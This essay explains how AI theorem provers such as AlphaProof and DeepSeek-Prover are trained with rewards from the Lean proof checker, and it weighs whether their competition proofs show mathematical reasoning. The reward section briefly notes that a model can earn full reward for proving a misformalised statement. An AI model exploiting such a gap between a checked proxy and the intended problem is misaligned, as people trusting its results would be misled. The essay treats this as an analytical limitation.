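# What reinforcement learning against formal proof checkers shows about mathematical reasoning

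## How a proof checker becomes a source of reward

Reinforcement learning against a formal proof checker is a method of training AI models to prove theorems. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. During training, the model writes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make accepted proofs more likely. No person has to grade the proofs, and a persuasive but wrong argument earns no reward. The best-known systems trained this way are AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, and the DeepSeek-Prover models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They learned to prove problems from mathematics competitions. People disagree about whether this is mathematical reasoning or something narrower that still produces correct proofs.

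### Lean, its tactics and its kernel

Most of these systems write their proofs in Lean, which is both a formal language and the program that checks proofs in that language. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Work in Lean begins with a formal statement, which is the theorem written as code, followed by the proof, also written as code. Lean treats a proposition as a type of data and a proof as an object of that type, so it checks a proof by checking that the object has the declared type.

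People rarely write that object out by hand. Instead, they use tactics, which are commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. A goal consists of a claim still to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's manual, explains that a tactic either fails or succeeds with a list of new goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Some tactics take one small step, such as naming a variable. Others run long automatic procedures that prove an algebraic identity or an inequality.

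The stronger tactics let a model prove many more theorems. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, gave the same kind of language model comparable training in Lean and in Metamath, a proof language without tactics, and tested both versions on the same 244 problems. With one attempt per problem, the Lean version proved 24.6% and the Metamath version proved 1.3%.

A tactic is a program and may contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on it. Each tactic builds part of a proof term, a fully explicit version of the proof, and the kernel checks the finished term. The kernel is the small part of Lean that makes the final decision, and Lean's manual describes it as doing nothing else. A faulty tactic can produce a baffling error message, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound kernel. Because the kernel could also have bugs, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a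 bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports. According to the same article, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, so confidence in the proof depends on this check.

Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of Lean definitions and proofs. *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026) reports that Mathlib held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors in July 2026. These totals somewhat overstate the human effort, because software generated many of the entries, as Rothgang notes in *Introduction to Mathlib*. A model can learn from Mathlib's human-written proofs before it receives any reward, and it can cite the library's results in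 its own proofs.

### A short proof, line by line

An OpenAI post about an early prover includes a proof short enough to follow in full. The problem, from the 2020 AMC 12B, an American high-school contest, is to prove that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n! is a perfect square for every whole number n from 9 upwards. Here n!, or n factorial, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 9, the value is 110 − 10 = 100, the square of 10.

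The code below is in Lean 3, an older version of Lean. A person wrote the first four rows, which make up the formal statement, and the model wrote the last three.

| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `(n : ℕ)` | Introduces n as a natural number. |
| `(h0 : 9 ≤ n)` | Adds the assumption that n is at least 9 and names it h0. |
| `∃ x : ℕ, (x:ℝ)^2 =` | Opens the claim: some natural number x exists whose square, taken as a real number, equals the expression in the next row. |
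| `(nat.factorial (n + 2) - nat.factorial (n + 1)) / nat.factorial n` | Completes the claim. |
| `use n + 1,` | Proposes n + 1 as the number x. The goal is now an equation with n + 1 in place of x. |
| `field_simp [nat.factorial_ne_zero, pow_succ'],` | Clears the denominator. The brackets hold two facts from Mathlib: a factorial is never zero, and a rule for expanding powers. |
| `ring_exp` | Checks the remaining algebra and closes the goal. |

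The argument takes one line on paper. Since (n + 2)! is (n + 2)(n + 1) · n! and (n + 1)! is (n + 1) · n!, dividing the difference by n! leaves (n + 2)(n + 1) − (n + 1), which is (n + 1)². The last two tactics do the equivalent algebra mechanically. `field_simp` removes any denominator it can show to be non-zero, as the tutorial *Combining tactics* explains. `ring_exp` belongs to a family of tactics that, according to Mathlib's documentation, rewrite both sides of an equation into a standard form and compare them.

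The tactics could not find n + 1. Mathematicians call such a value a witness, meaning an object that shows an existence claim to be true. A chess program picks from a finite list of legal moves, but infinitely many expressions could follow `use`, and OpenAI stresses that its model generated this one itself. If the model had written n + 2, the remaining equation would have been false, and no sound tactic could have proved it.

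The formal version is also easier than the contest problem in one respect. Contestants had to choose from five descriptions of the expression, but the formal statement in effect includes the answer, "perfect square". Zheng and colleagues followed this convention for multiple-choice questions throughout their collection. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that n is at least 9, because the identity holds for every natural number.

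### From acceptance to reward

OpenAI compared the checker's verdict to the result of a game. Programs had learned to play Go at a superhuman level from wins and losses alone, and formal mathematics has a similarly automatic test of success. The simplest reward based on this test, the verifier reward, is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it does not.

The thing that the reward changes is the policy, meaning the model's probabilities for what to write next. A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Multiplying these along a complete proof y gives the probability π(y | x) that the model writes y when it receives the statement x. If r(x, y) is the reward, the average reward on that statement is

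J(x) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y),

with the sum running over everything the model might write. Because r is always 0 or 1, J(x) is simply the probability that one attempt succeeds. Training nudges the model's internal parameters in the direction that raises J. In the most basic version of the calculation, an accepted proof pushes up the probability of each piece of text in it, and a rejected proof contributes nothing. After the factorial proof succeeds, for instance, `use n + 1` becomes more probable in that position, and because the same parameters govern every other problem, the model may also become readier to try simple expressions as witnesses elsewhere.

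OpenAI's prover learned by an even simpler procedure. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, the paper behind the post. They started with a 774-million-parameter model trained on a large amount of web text and then on human proofs from Mathlib. They ran it on a set of formal statements without proofs, kept the proofs that Lean accepted, retrained the model on them and repeated the process. After eight rounds, the prover solved 41.2% of a standard set of competition problems, compared with the previous best of 29.3%.

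Later systems use the rejected attempts too. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) took 256 problems at each training step and had the model write 32 attempted proofs for each, so Lean had 8,192 proofs to check before each update to the policy. Their algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. The reward of 1 or 0 was the main signal, but early in training they also penalised proofs that departed from the model's own plan.

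This reward carries very little information. A valid proof earns the same reward whether it is three lines long or a thousand, and whether it is an illuminating argument or a brute calculation. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, a correct theorem of no interest. The reward also does not depend on whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means. Only the proof's validity affects the score, so a model can earn full reward for proving a misformalisation, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem.

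### How researchers count successes

Provers usually get more than one attempt at a problem, so the standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four problems and succeeds ten times on the first, five on the second, once on the third and never on the fourth. Its pass@1 is the average success rate, (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0) / 4, or 40%. Its pass@10 is 75%, because it proved three of the four problems at least once. The single success on the third problem adds 2.5 points to pass@1 and 25 points to pass@10.

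For values of k in between, researchers calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random include at least one success. With n attempts and c successes on a problem, this is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five attempts drawn from the ten at the third problem include the successful one half the time, and pass@5 over the four problems is about 62%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the measured success rate, gives results that are consistently too low. On the third problem, it gives 41% instead of 50%.

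Scores therefore mean little without k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 82.4% on one benchmark of 244 problems with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192, so 256 times as many attempts yielded about sixteen more proofs. Papers also define an attempt differently. Ren and colleagues count one proof that the model writes from start to finish. Polu and colleagues count a search that may expand 512 goals and try eight tactics on each, so a single attempt can involve some 4,000 calls to the model.

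### The competition problems

That benchmark of 244 problems is the test half of miniF2F, a collection of 488 formal statements that Zheng and colleagues published in 2021. Developers may use the other half, the validation set, while building a system, and they use the test half to measure the result. Each half has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 60 from the American school contests AMC and AIME, 130 from MATH (a dataset of exercises graded by difficulty), and 34 that the compilers added from other school and undergraduate material. Most of the problems are in algebra, number theory and inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in the formal languages of the time.

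Without any learning, a program that tried 17 tactics in a fixed order proved 18% of the test half of miniF2F. In October 2025, *Ax-Prover* (2025) described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best systems' scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between them.

PutnamBench is harder and draws on the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada with twelve problems in two three-hour sessions. The median score is typically zero out of 120, according to the benchmark's website (University of Texas at Austin, *PutnamBench*). The problems require university subjects, such as analysis and abstract algebra, that the Olympiad leaves out. About 60% of them require the contestant to find an answer as well as prove it. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keeps these answers separate from the formal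 statements, so a tester can either supply the answer or make the prover find it.

When the benchmark appeared with 640 problems in Lean, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 proved one, given ten attempts at each. The proof is much like the factorial example. The task is to find positive whole numbers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1, given a and b of at least 2. GPT-4 proposed a − 1, b − 1 and 1, and automatic tactics completed the proof. So a model did not need to be a specialised prover to produce a proof of this kind. Two years later the collection had grown to 672 problems, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) solved them all by August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 per problem. It also found 28 formal statements that did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted the corrections.

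The International Mathematical Olympiad, or IMO, is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Contestants face six problems over two days and write full proofs, each worth up to seven points. The problems are new every year, which makes the IMO a better test than a fixed collection, whose solutions may already be in a model's training data. In 2019 a group of Lean researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal while both receiving and answering the problems in formal code. A Google system that used Lean fell one point short of gold in 2024, and a system from the start-up Harmonic that also relies on Lean reached gold-medal level in 2025.

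AI provers can solve competition mathematics problems, but it is less clear what their success shows about mathematical reasoning. A student who wrote n + 1 in the margin and then finished the algebra would get credit for an insight. OpenAI's model wrote the same expression after training that rewarded only proofs that the checker accepted. It also had a formal statement written by a person, tactics to finish the algebra, and thousands of attempts available.

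## The view that rewarding accepted proofs produces mathematical reasoning

Many of the people who built these systems think a model that writes `n + 1` deserves the same credit as a student who writes it. OpenAI concluded from its 2022 results that deep learning models are "capable of non-trivial mathematical reasoning" when they interact with a formal system. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof as a system for "formal math reasoning". David Silver, an adviser to the AlphaProof project, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious claim. They treat AlphaProof as an early sign that machines will soon learn mostly from their own experience.

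### The argument from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn from the results of their own actions instead of imitating people. Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, which can make them competent at a huge range of tasks. But good human data is running out, and no existing text contains a theorem that nobody has thought of. Data from a system's own actions improves as the system does, because a stronger system attempts harder things.

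Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that depend on a person's opinion of the work. If an expert scores each action before anyone sees its consequences, the system can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from what actually happens, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. In their thought experiment, a system that learned to imitate human thinking 1,000 years ago might have reasoned about physics in religious terms, and one from 300 years ago in Newton's terms. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and a system that only imitates people can't do such tests.

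A proof checker's verdict is a grounded reward in this sense. Applied to formal proof, the case has four premises:

1. The checker responds only to validity, so a persuasive style earns nothing.
2. The model improves through its own attempts, beyond what it copied from people.
3. The proofs it finds are new.
4. Some of those proofs need ideas that expert mathematicians call non-obvious.

Someone could accept all four and still deny that the system reasons. The argument also depends on a view of what reasoning is, roughly that a system reasons if it can reliably find valid chains of steps to conclusions it has not met before. Silver and Sutton come closest to defending such a view when they cite the hypothesis that maximising a single reward may be enough to produce broad intelligence. They explain that even a simple goal can demand many skills in a complex environment. By the same logic,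 if only reasoning can produce proofs of hard theorems, then a system that keeps earning reward for such proofs has learned to reason. Most of the disagreement is about whether only reasoning can produce them.

Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof among the methods that can solve open-ended problems. They also concede that earlier reinforcement learning mastered board games and video games but did not carry over to the real world, where problems are open-ended and success is hard to define. Formal proof looks more like a game than an open-ended problem on this description, because someone fixes the theorem in advance and the checker defines success exactly.

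The premise about style is the best supported, because it follows from how the kernel works. Google DeepMind says it works in Lean because proofs can be checked automatically. Models that reason in ordinary language have far more data to learn from, but they can produce plausible but wrong intermediate steps.

### Forerunners in 2018 and 2022

The idea that a prover could improve through its own attempts is older than AlphaProof. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, tested it on a connection prover, a much simpler program with no language model. A connection prover assumes that the theorem is false and looks for contradictions. It builds a tree of claims and closes a branch once that branch contains both a claim and its negation. If every branch closes, the assumption is false and the theorem is proved.

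Such provers normally choose what to try next using rules that people designed. Kaliszyk and colleagues removed those rules and started with a program that took random steps. They added a search that kept track of promising branches, and after each round of attempts they trained two predictors on the results. One estimated which step to take, and the other how likely a position was to lead to a proof. To train the second, they scored positions from failed attempts as 0 and positions from successful attempts as 1, less a small discount for each remaining step. The predictors then guided the next round.

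The problems came from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics. The program trained on 29,272 of them and was tested on 3,252 others, with a limit of 200,000 steps per problem. Choosing steps at random proved 431 of the test problems, and the search without learning proved 804. A conventional prover with human-designed rules proved 1,143. After learning, the program proved 1,624, 42% more than the conventional prover. Published improvements in the field usually run from 3% to 10%.

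The rise from 804 to 1,624 is the best evidence here for improvement through a system's own attempts, since the program learned from its own runs and not from Mizar's human proofs. The step limit somewhat favored the trained version, which took about four times as long per step. But a limit twenty times higher raised the conventional prover's total across the whole collection by only about a fifth, so the extra time does not account for the gain. The experiment has little bearing on non-obvious ideas, because the program chose each step from a finite list and never had to write a mathematical expression of its own.

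OpenAI's 2022 prover did have to write expressions. OpenAI said the methods that succeeded at board games might fail here, partly because there are infinitely many expressions to choose from and partly because a prover has no opponent. A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its games get harder as it improves. A prover that attempts a theorem far beyond its ability fails without producing an easier theorem to try first. In place of an opponent, OpenAI used statements that people had collected, ranging from easy to hard.

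The prover's jump over the previous best score on miniF2F is further evidence that a model can improve through its own attempts. The gain is harder to attribute to those attempts than the 2018 result, because the model had already trained on human proofs from Mathlib and people had chosen the hardest practice statements to resemble the test.

OpenAI also published proofs to show that its model could produce original expressions. One of them proves an inequality adapted from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

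a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

The whole proof is one call to `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that gives the goal. The model handed it three facts: that (b − a)², (c − b)² and (c − a)² are never negative. These are the right facts, because the right-hand side minus the left-hand side equals

½[(b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)²],

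and in a triangle no factor in that expression is negative. OpenAI describes the three facts as the model's own invention. But squares of differences are a standard first guess for an inequality, and the same three squares turn up at the end of another proof in the same post. The model had learned to write useful expressions, though an expert would hardly call this one non-obvious. OpenAI was careful about the level it had reached, too: the prover solved hard Olympiad problems only occasionally and was still very far from the best students.

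### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind had used to master chess, shogi and Go. In those games, AlphaZero learned which moves to consider by playing against itself. In AlphaProof, the moves are proof steps in Lean, and a win is a finished proof that Lean accepts.

The AlphaProof team started from a pretrained language model and trained it on Lean's main library, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post that draws on a talk by Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders. This taught the model Lean and its common proof steps. Silver and Sutton say that humans contributed about 100,000 formal proofs.

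A prover needs this head start because if it can't yet write valid Lean, it never completes a proof and never gets a reward to learn from. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, and they also found they had to start with human-written material, since producing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself.

The team next needed a supply of problems, so it adapted Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The resulting collection had 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The statements came without proofs, which AlphaProof had to find itself.

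For these statements AlphaProof looked for either a proof or a disproof. The translations contained mistakes, but with disproofs the model could learn some correct mathematics even from a bad translation. Suppose a problem says that n² > n for every whole number above 1, and the translation omits "above 1". The formal statement is then false, and AlphaProof can disprove it by giving 0 as a counterexample, since 0² is not greater than 0. Lean checks this disproof as it would any proof.

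As with OpenAI's prover, each proof that Lean verified became training data for the next round. DeepMind ran this loop in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad, and again during the contest on variations of each problem.

Kripner and Straka's system, NanoProof, spends less training time on theorems that it always or never proves, to focus on those at the edge of its ability. It mixes human proofs back in to keep training stable. It also gives a higher reward to proofs with a shorter longest branch, so the reward depends on more than acceptance. NanoProof proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. That score reflects the whole training method, including the human proofs, and does not isolate the reward's contribution.

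The same problem affects the evidence from AlphaProof. Silver and Sutton report that it generated a hundred million proofs by interacting with Lean, about a thousand for every human proof it began with. This supports the premise that the model improved through its own attempts, but the ratio does not measure how much it learned from each set of proofs. A small set of human proofs could have taught the model most of the steps it later combined in new ways. People also wrote the problems the model practised on.

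### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's six Olympiad problems, together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry.

| Problem | Subject | Contestants with full marks | Program that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Most | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | About a third | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Almost none | None |
| 4 | Geometry | Most | AlphaGeometry 2 |
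| 5 | Combinatorics | About a third | None |
| 6 | Algebra | Five of 609 | AlphaProof |

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions by the contest's rules. All four solutions earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. The threshold for a gold medal was 29 points, which 58 contestants reached, so one point of partial credit on either combinatorics problem would have been enough for gold.

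Silver and Sutton credit the medal to AlphaProof, but AlphaGeometry 2 earned seven of the 28 points. That program pairs a language model with an engine that works out the consequences of a diagram. Its language model learned from synthetic geometry data instead of from Lean's feedback, so only AlphaProof's 21 points bear on the argument.

The programs also had much more time than the contestants, who get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind reports that one problem took minutes and the others took up to three days. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) quotes Gowers as writing that human competitors with that much time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher". In the same comment, he called the result "well beyond what automatic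 theorem provers could do before" and expected the times to come down. The extra days weaken the comparison with human medallists but don't affect whether the proofs were valid or new.

People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gowers mentioned this as a qualification but held that "the essential mathematics was done by the program". The translation could be difficult. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that DeepMind's staff spent more than a day expressing Problem 5 in Lean. The problem was to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid of hidden monsters, and AlphaProof made no progress on it.

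A more serious doubt was whether people had given AlphaProof the answers. All three problems it solved ask the contestant to find something and then prove it correct. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, confirmed on the team's behalf that AlphaProof received a statement with a blank where the answer belonged. Some readers in the LessWrong discussion had concluded that people supplied the answer to Problem 6, because the formal statement DeepMind published includes it (the answer is 2). Gowers explained that the system generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a short list of those left. Gemini produced the guesses, so Lean's reward did not directly train that part of the system, but it did train AlphaProof to find the disproofs that eliminated the wrong answers.

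### New proofs and non-obvious ideas

AlphaProof's result in the contest is strong evidence that it did not simply reproduce proofs from its training data. Po-Shen Loh, who coached the United States team for ten years, explained that the national coaches work to exclude any problem that resembles an earlier one. They sometimes find a similar problem in an obscure competition and drop the new one. Loh therefore thought that AlphaProof had done something quite different from pattern-matching on standard tests, and he described the achievement as close to the heart of discovery.

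But new problems do not always need new methods. In the thread that Wieser opened, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough for every Olympiad problem. AlphaProof's success is therefore much stronger evidence that it found new proofs than that it found new kinds of proof.

AlphaProof's proofs did not look human. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works with Lean, found that the solution to Problem 2 opens with a proof by induction on the number 12. Induction normally proves a claim for every whole number, by proving a first case and then showing that each case leads to the next. Since 12 is a single number, induction was unnecessary. AlphaProof proved the entire theorem inside the first case, and the second part was trivial. Another participant compared this to the pointless moves that DeepMind's Go program made once it was sure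 to win, because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought the odd code looked more like "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than like a language model that had read human proofs.

These oddities support two of the premises. The checker accepted an ugly proof as readily as an elegant one, and the model was writing in a way it could not have copied from people. Silver and Sutton also stress that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But strange code can express ordinary mathematics, as it does in Problem 2.

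The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The only answer is a = b = 1, and the key to the proof is the number ab + 1. If a = 2 and b = 3, for example, then ab + 1 is 7. When n is 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, and their greatest common divisor is 35, a multiple of 7. When n is 6, they are 67 and 731, and the divisor falls to 1. The divisor is a multiple of 7 again every six steps, so it never stops changing.

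The general proof follows the same pattern. Since ab + 1 shares no factor with a or b, the remainders of aⁿ and bⁿ on division by ab + 1 repeat in a cycle. At one point in each cycle, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a. If their greatest common divisor equaled a fixed number g for every large n, then ab + 1 would divide g, and therefore both numbers for every large n. But at another point in the cycle, aⁿ and bⁿ both leave a remainder of 1, so ab + 1 would divide both b + 1 and a + 1, which is possible only if a and b are both 1.

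Once someone has thought of ab + 1, the rest of the solution is fairly routine, as the problem's author said. *AlphaProof and the IMO* found that AlphaProof's solution largely matches an official one, apart from the order of two steps. The blog's writer also gave the problem to two general-purpose language models. Neither solved it in about a dozen tries, but when told to consider ab + 1, one of them, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, produced a valid proof in ordinary language. Finding ab + 1 was therefore the main obstacle for that model, and AlphaProof had done it without a hint. However, the writer suspected that a little more training would have let the general model find it too.

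Problem 6 was much harder for people. It concerns functions that take a rational number, meaning a whole number or a fraction, and return another. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the condition. For every x and y, the function f must satisfy at least one of these equations:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

For such a function, f(r) + f(−r) can take at most two different values. A proof has to show that no such function gives more than two values and that some function gives two. The simplest candidates, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, satisfy the condition but give only the value 0. One function that gives two values rounds x down to a whole number and then subtracts the part that the rounding removed. It turns 2.5 into 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and −2.5 into −3 − 0.5 = −3.5, so the sum is −2. For whole numbers the sum is 0.

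Gowers found it "very impressive" that the program could produce "a non-obvious construction like this", and said it was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. DeepMind's post does not identify the construction he meant, but Problem 6 requires one. His remark is the most direct support for the premise about non-obvious ideas, since it comes from a leading mathematician who had marked the proofs.

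The rest of AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 is less impressive. A typical human solution builds up general facts about these functions, for example that they never take the same value twice, and each fact helps to prove the next. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports finding no such progression in AlphaProof's argument that two values are the maximum. The argument works through a very long series of cases, which the writer called "a complete grind". It is unlike any human solution the writer had seen, so it is evidence of novelty, but it is weaker evidence of non-obvious ideas than the single expression ab + 1 in the solution to the easier Problem 2.

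## The views that these systems show less than that

A program with good materials, many attempts and no insight might also produce a long case-by-case proof. Some critics give most of the credit for these proofs to people and computing power. Others accept that the systems find proofs themselves, but hold that finding proofs is only part of mathematical reasoning.

### Credit to people and computing power

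The factorial proof from OpenAI's early prover shows how little a model may need to add. People had supplied the statement, the library and the tactics, so the main thing left to find was `n + 1`. An untrained program could have found the proof on its second try by testing `n`, `n + 1`, `n + 2` and so on, running the same two algebra tactics after each, and using Lean to reject the failures.

Put generally, the argument is this:

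1. People supplied the library, the tactics, the practice problems and often the formal statements.
2. The systems tried very many candidates, and the checker discarded the bad ones automatically.
3. With such materials and so many tries, a system can prove competition problems without reasoning.
4. The proofs are therefore no evidence that it reasons.

Everyone accepts the human contributions and the number of tries, but people disagree about whether these are enough to explain the proofs. Kevin Buzzard's remark that a small list of techniques covers every Olympiad problem makes it more plausible that they are, because a short list is easier to try in full.

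AI models often write several solutions to a problem and submit the one they grade highest. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025), Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compares this to letting several students work separately and then hand in only their best solution, which would probably raise human scores too. If ten students each have a one-in-five chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The students would still have to recognise the right solution, but a prover that works in Lean has a checker to do that. Riehl adds that the systems that wrote Lean proofs at the 2025 Olympiad needed specially written versions of the questions and still took days.

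The mathematician Nestor Guillen credits people in a friendlier spirit. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in any new and insightful idea that a language model produces. He found support in a 2026 result about the equations of fluid flow, which Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge obtained with AI's help. Buckmaster gave considerable credit for the construction to the ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

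The point about human inputs applies to people as well. Olympiad contestants don't write the problems either, and they learn their techniques from coaches and books. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medalist William Thurston (1994) wrote that those who see the way to a proof "are not doing it on their own", because they rely on understanding they have gleaned from other mathematicians. As a graduate student, he was at first suspicious that he could cite established theorems without reading all the papers that proved them. A model that cites Mathlib is doing much the same. Relying on inherited material may reduce the credit a system deserves for a particular proof, but it doesn't mean the system isn't reasoning.

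A better objection is that people seem to need far fewer tries than these systems do. Bengio and Whitammer (2024) observe in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* that human minds seem to find good paths while considering very few candidates compared with DeepMind's Go program.

But blind trial soon becomes impractical as proofs get longer. Suppose a proof has ten steps, with ten plausible options at each, which makes ten billion candidates. If a trained model finds the proof about once in a thousand tries, training has made success ten million times more likely, and the large number of tries accounts only for the remaining factor of a thousand. In Kaliszyk and colleagues' 2018 experiment, a real but much simpler case, learning doubled the number of theorems their program proved within the same limit on steps. So whether materials and tries are enough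 is partly a question of measurement, and the answer may differ between a seven-line proof and a very long one.

People also contributed less than the argument suggests in one respect. They gave the models a great deal of mathematics to learn from, but they did not have to explain how mathematicians think. Timothy Gowers, who marked AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, has a group at Cambridge that studies how people find proofs, hoping to get computers to do the same. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) admits that language models can now prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, which removes one of the main motivations for its work.

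### Proving as one part of mathematical reasoning

In the letter that Gowers declined to sign, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, make a different complaint. They wrote it in September 2026, and Tao, one of the twenty-five, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that thousands of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding.

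The declaration is about large language models and the companies that make them, but its argument also applies to formal provers. Mathematical reasoning includes choosing questions, forming concepts and explaining why a result holds, as well as finding proofs. A prover trained on accepted proofs is given its questions, works mostly with definitions already in the library, and gets the same reward for an opaque proof as for an illuminating one. Its success is therefore evidence only about finding proofs.

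The key word in the declaration is "proxy". The medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods. The case for AlphaProof relies on a similar inference, from a hard proof to the reasoning that must have produced it. But mathematicians learned to trust that inference by watching other people, and a machine may reach the same result in a different way. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also signed, told reporters that airdropping someone on the summit of Mount Everest is very different from climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026).

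Thurston had made much of this argument three decades earlier. He described a popular caricature of mathematics, the definition-theorem-proof model, in which mathematicians start with some basic structures and axioms, take important questions already stated as formal propositions, and look for a chain of deductions that proves or disproves each one. Thurston objected that this model doesn't explain where the questions come from. The caricature describes AlphaProof fairly accurately, since it received formal statements and looked for a proof or disproof of each.

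In Thurston's view, the real product of mathematics is human understanding. He wrote that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that a list wasn't what they wanted. He gave a similar explanation for the controversy over the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought that few people doubted the result, and that the controversy arose because people still wanted a proof they could understand.

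Thurston also worried about what gets lost in formal definitions. A derivative, for example, can be the slope of a curve, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a function, or what the function looks like under an ever stronger microscope. These are different ways of thinking about one object, and he found that their differences start to disappear when someone translates them into precise definitions. A formal library could therefore contain a good definition of the derivative without much of what a mathematician knows about it.

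In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem that he knew to be true from the moment he conceived it. He expected the proof to be straightforward, although he balked at writing out the hundreds of pages of detail. The hard part was sensing that there should be a theorem of this kind and finding a framework in which it was easy to state. Once he had the right definitions, the rest more or less followed. If someone had given a prover the finished statement, Bessis would already have done the hard part.

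When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. He started by writing down the differences between neighboring cubes: 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, and the differences between those are always 6. He eventually noticed that taking differences of nth powers repeatedly always leads to a constant sequence of n!. This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, and a checker that rewarded only a proof of it would have scored his work 0, but he understood the topic much better when he later met it in his education.

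### A reward for interesting theorems

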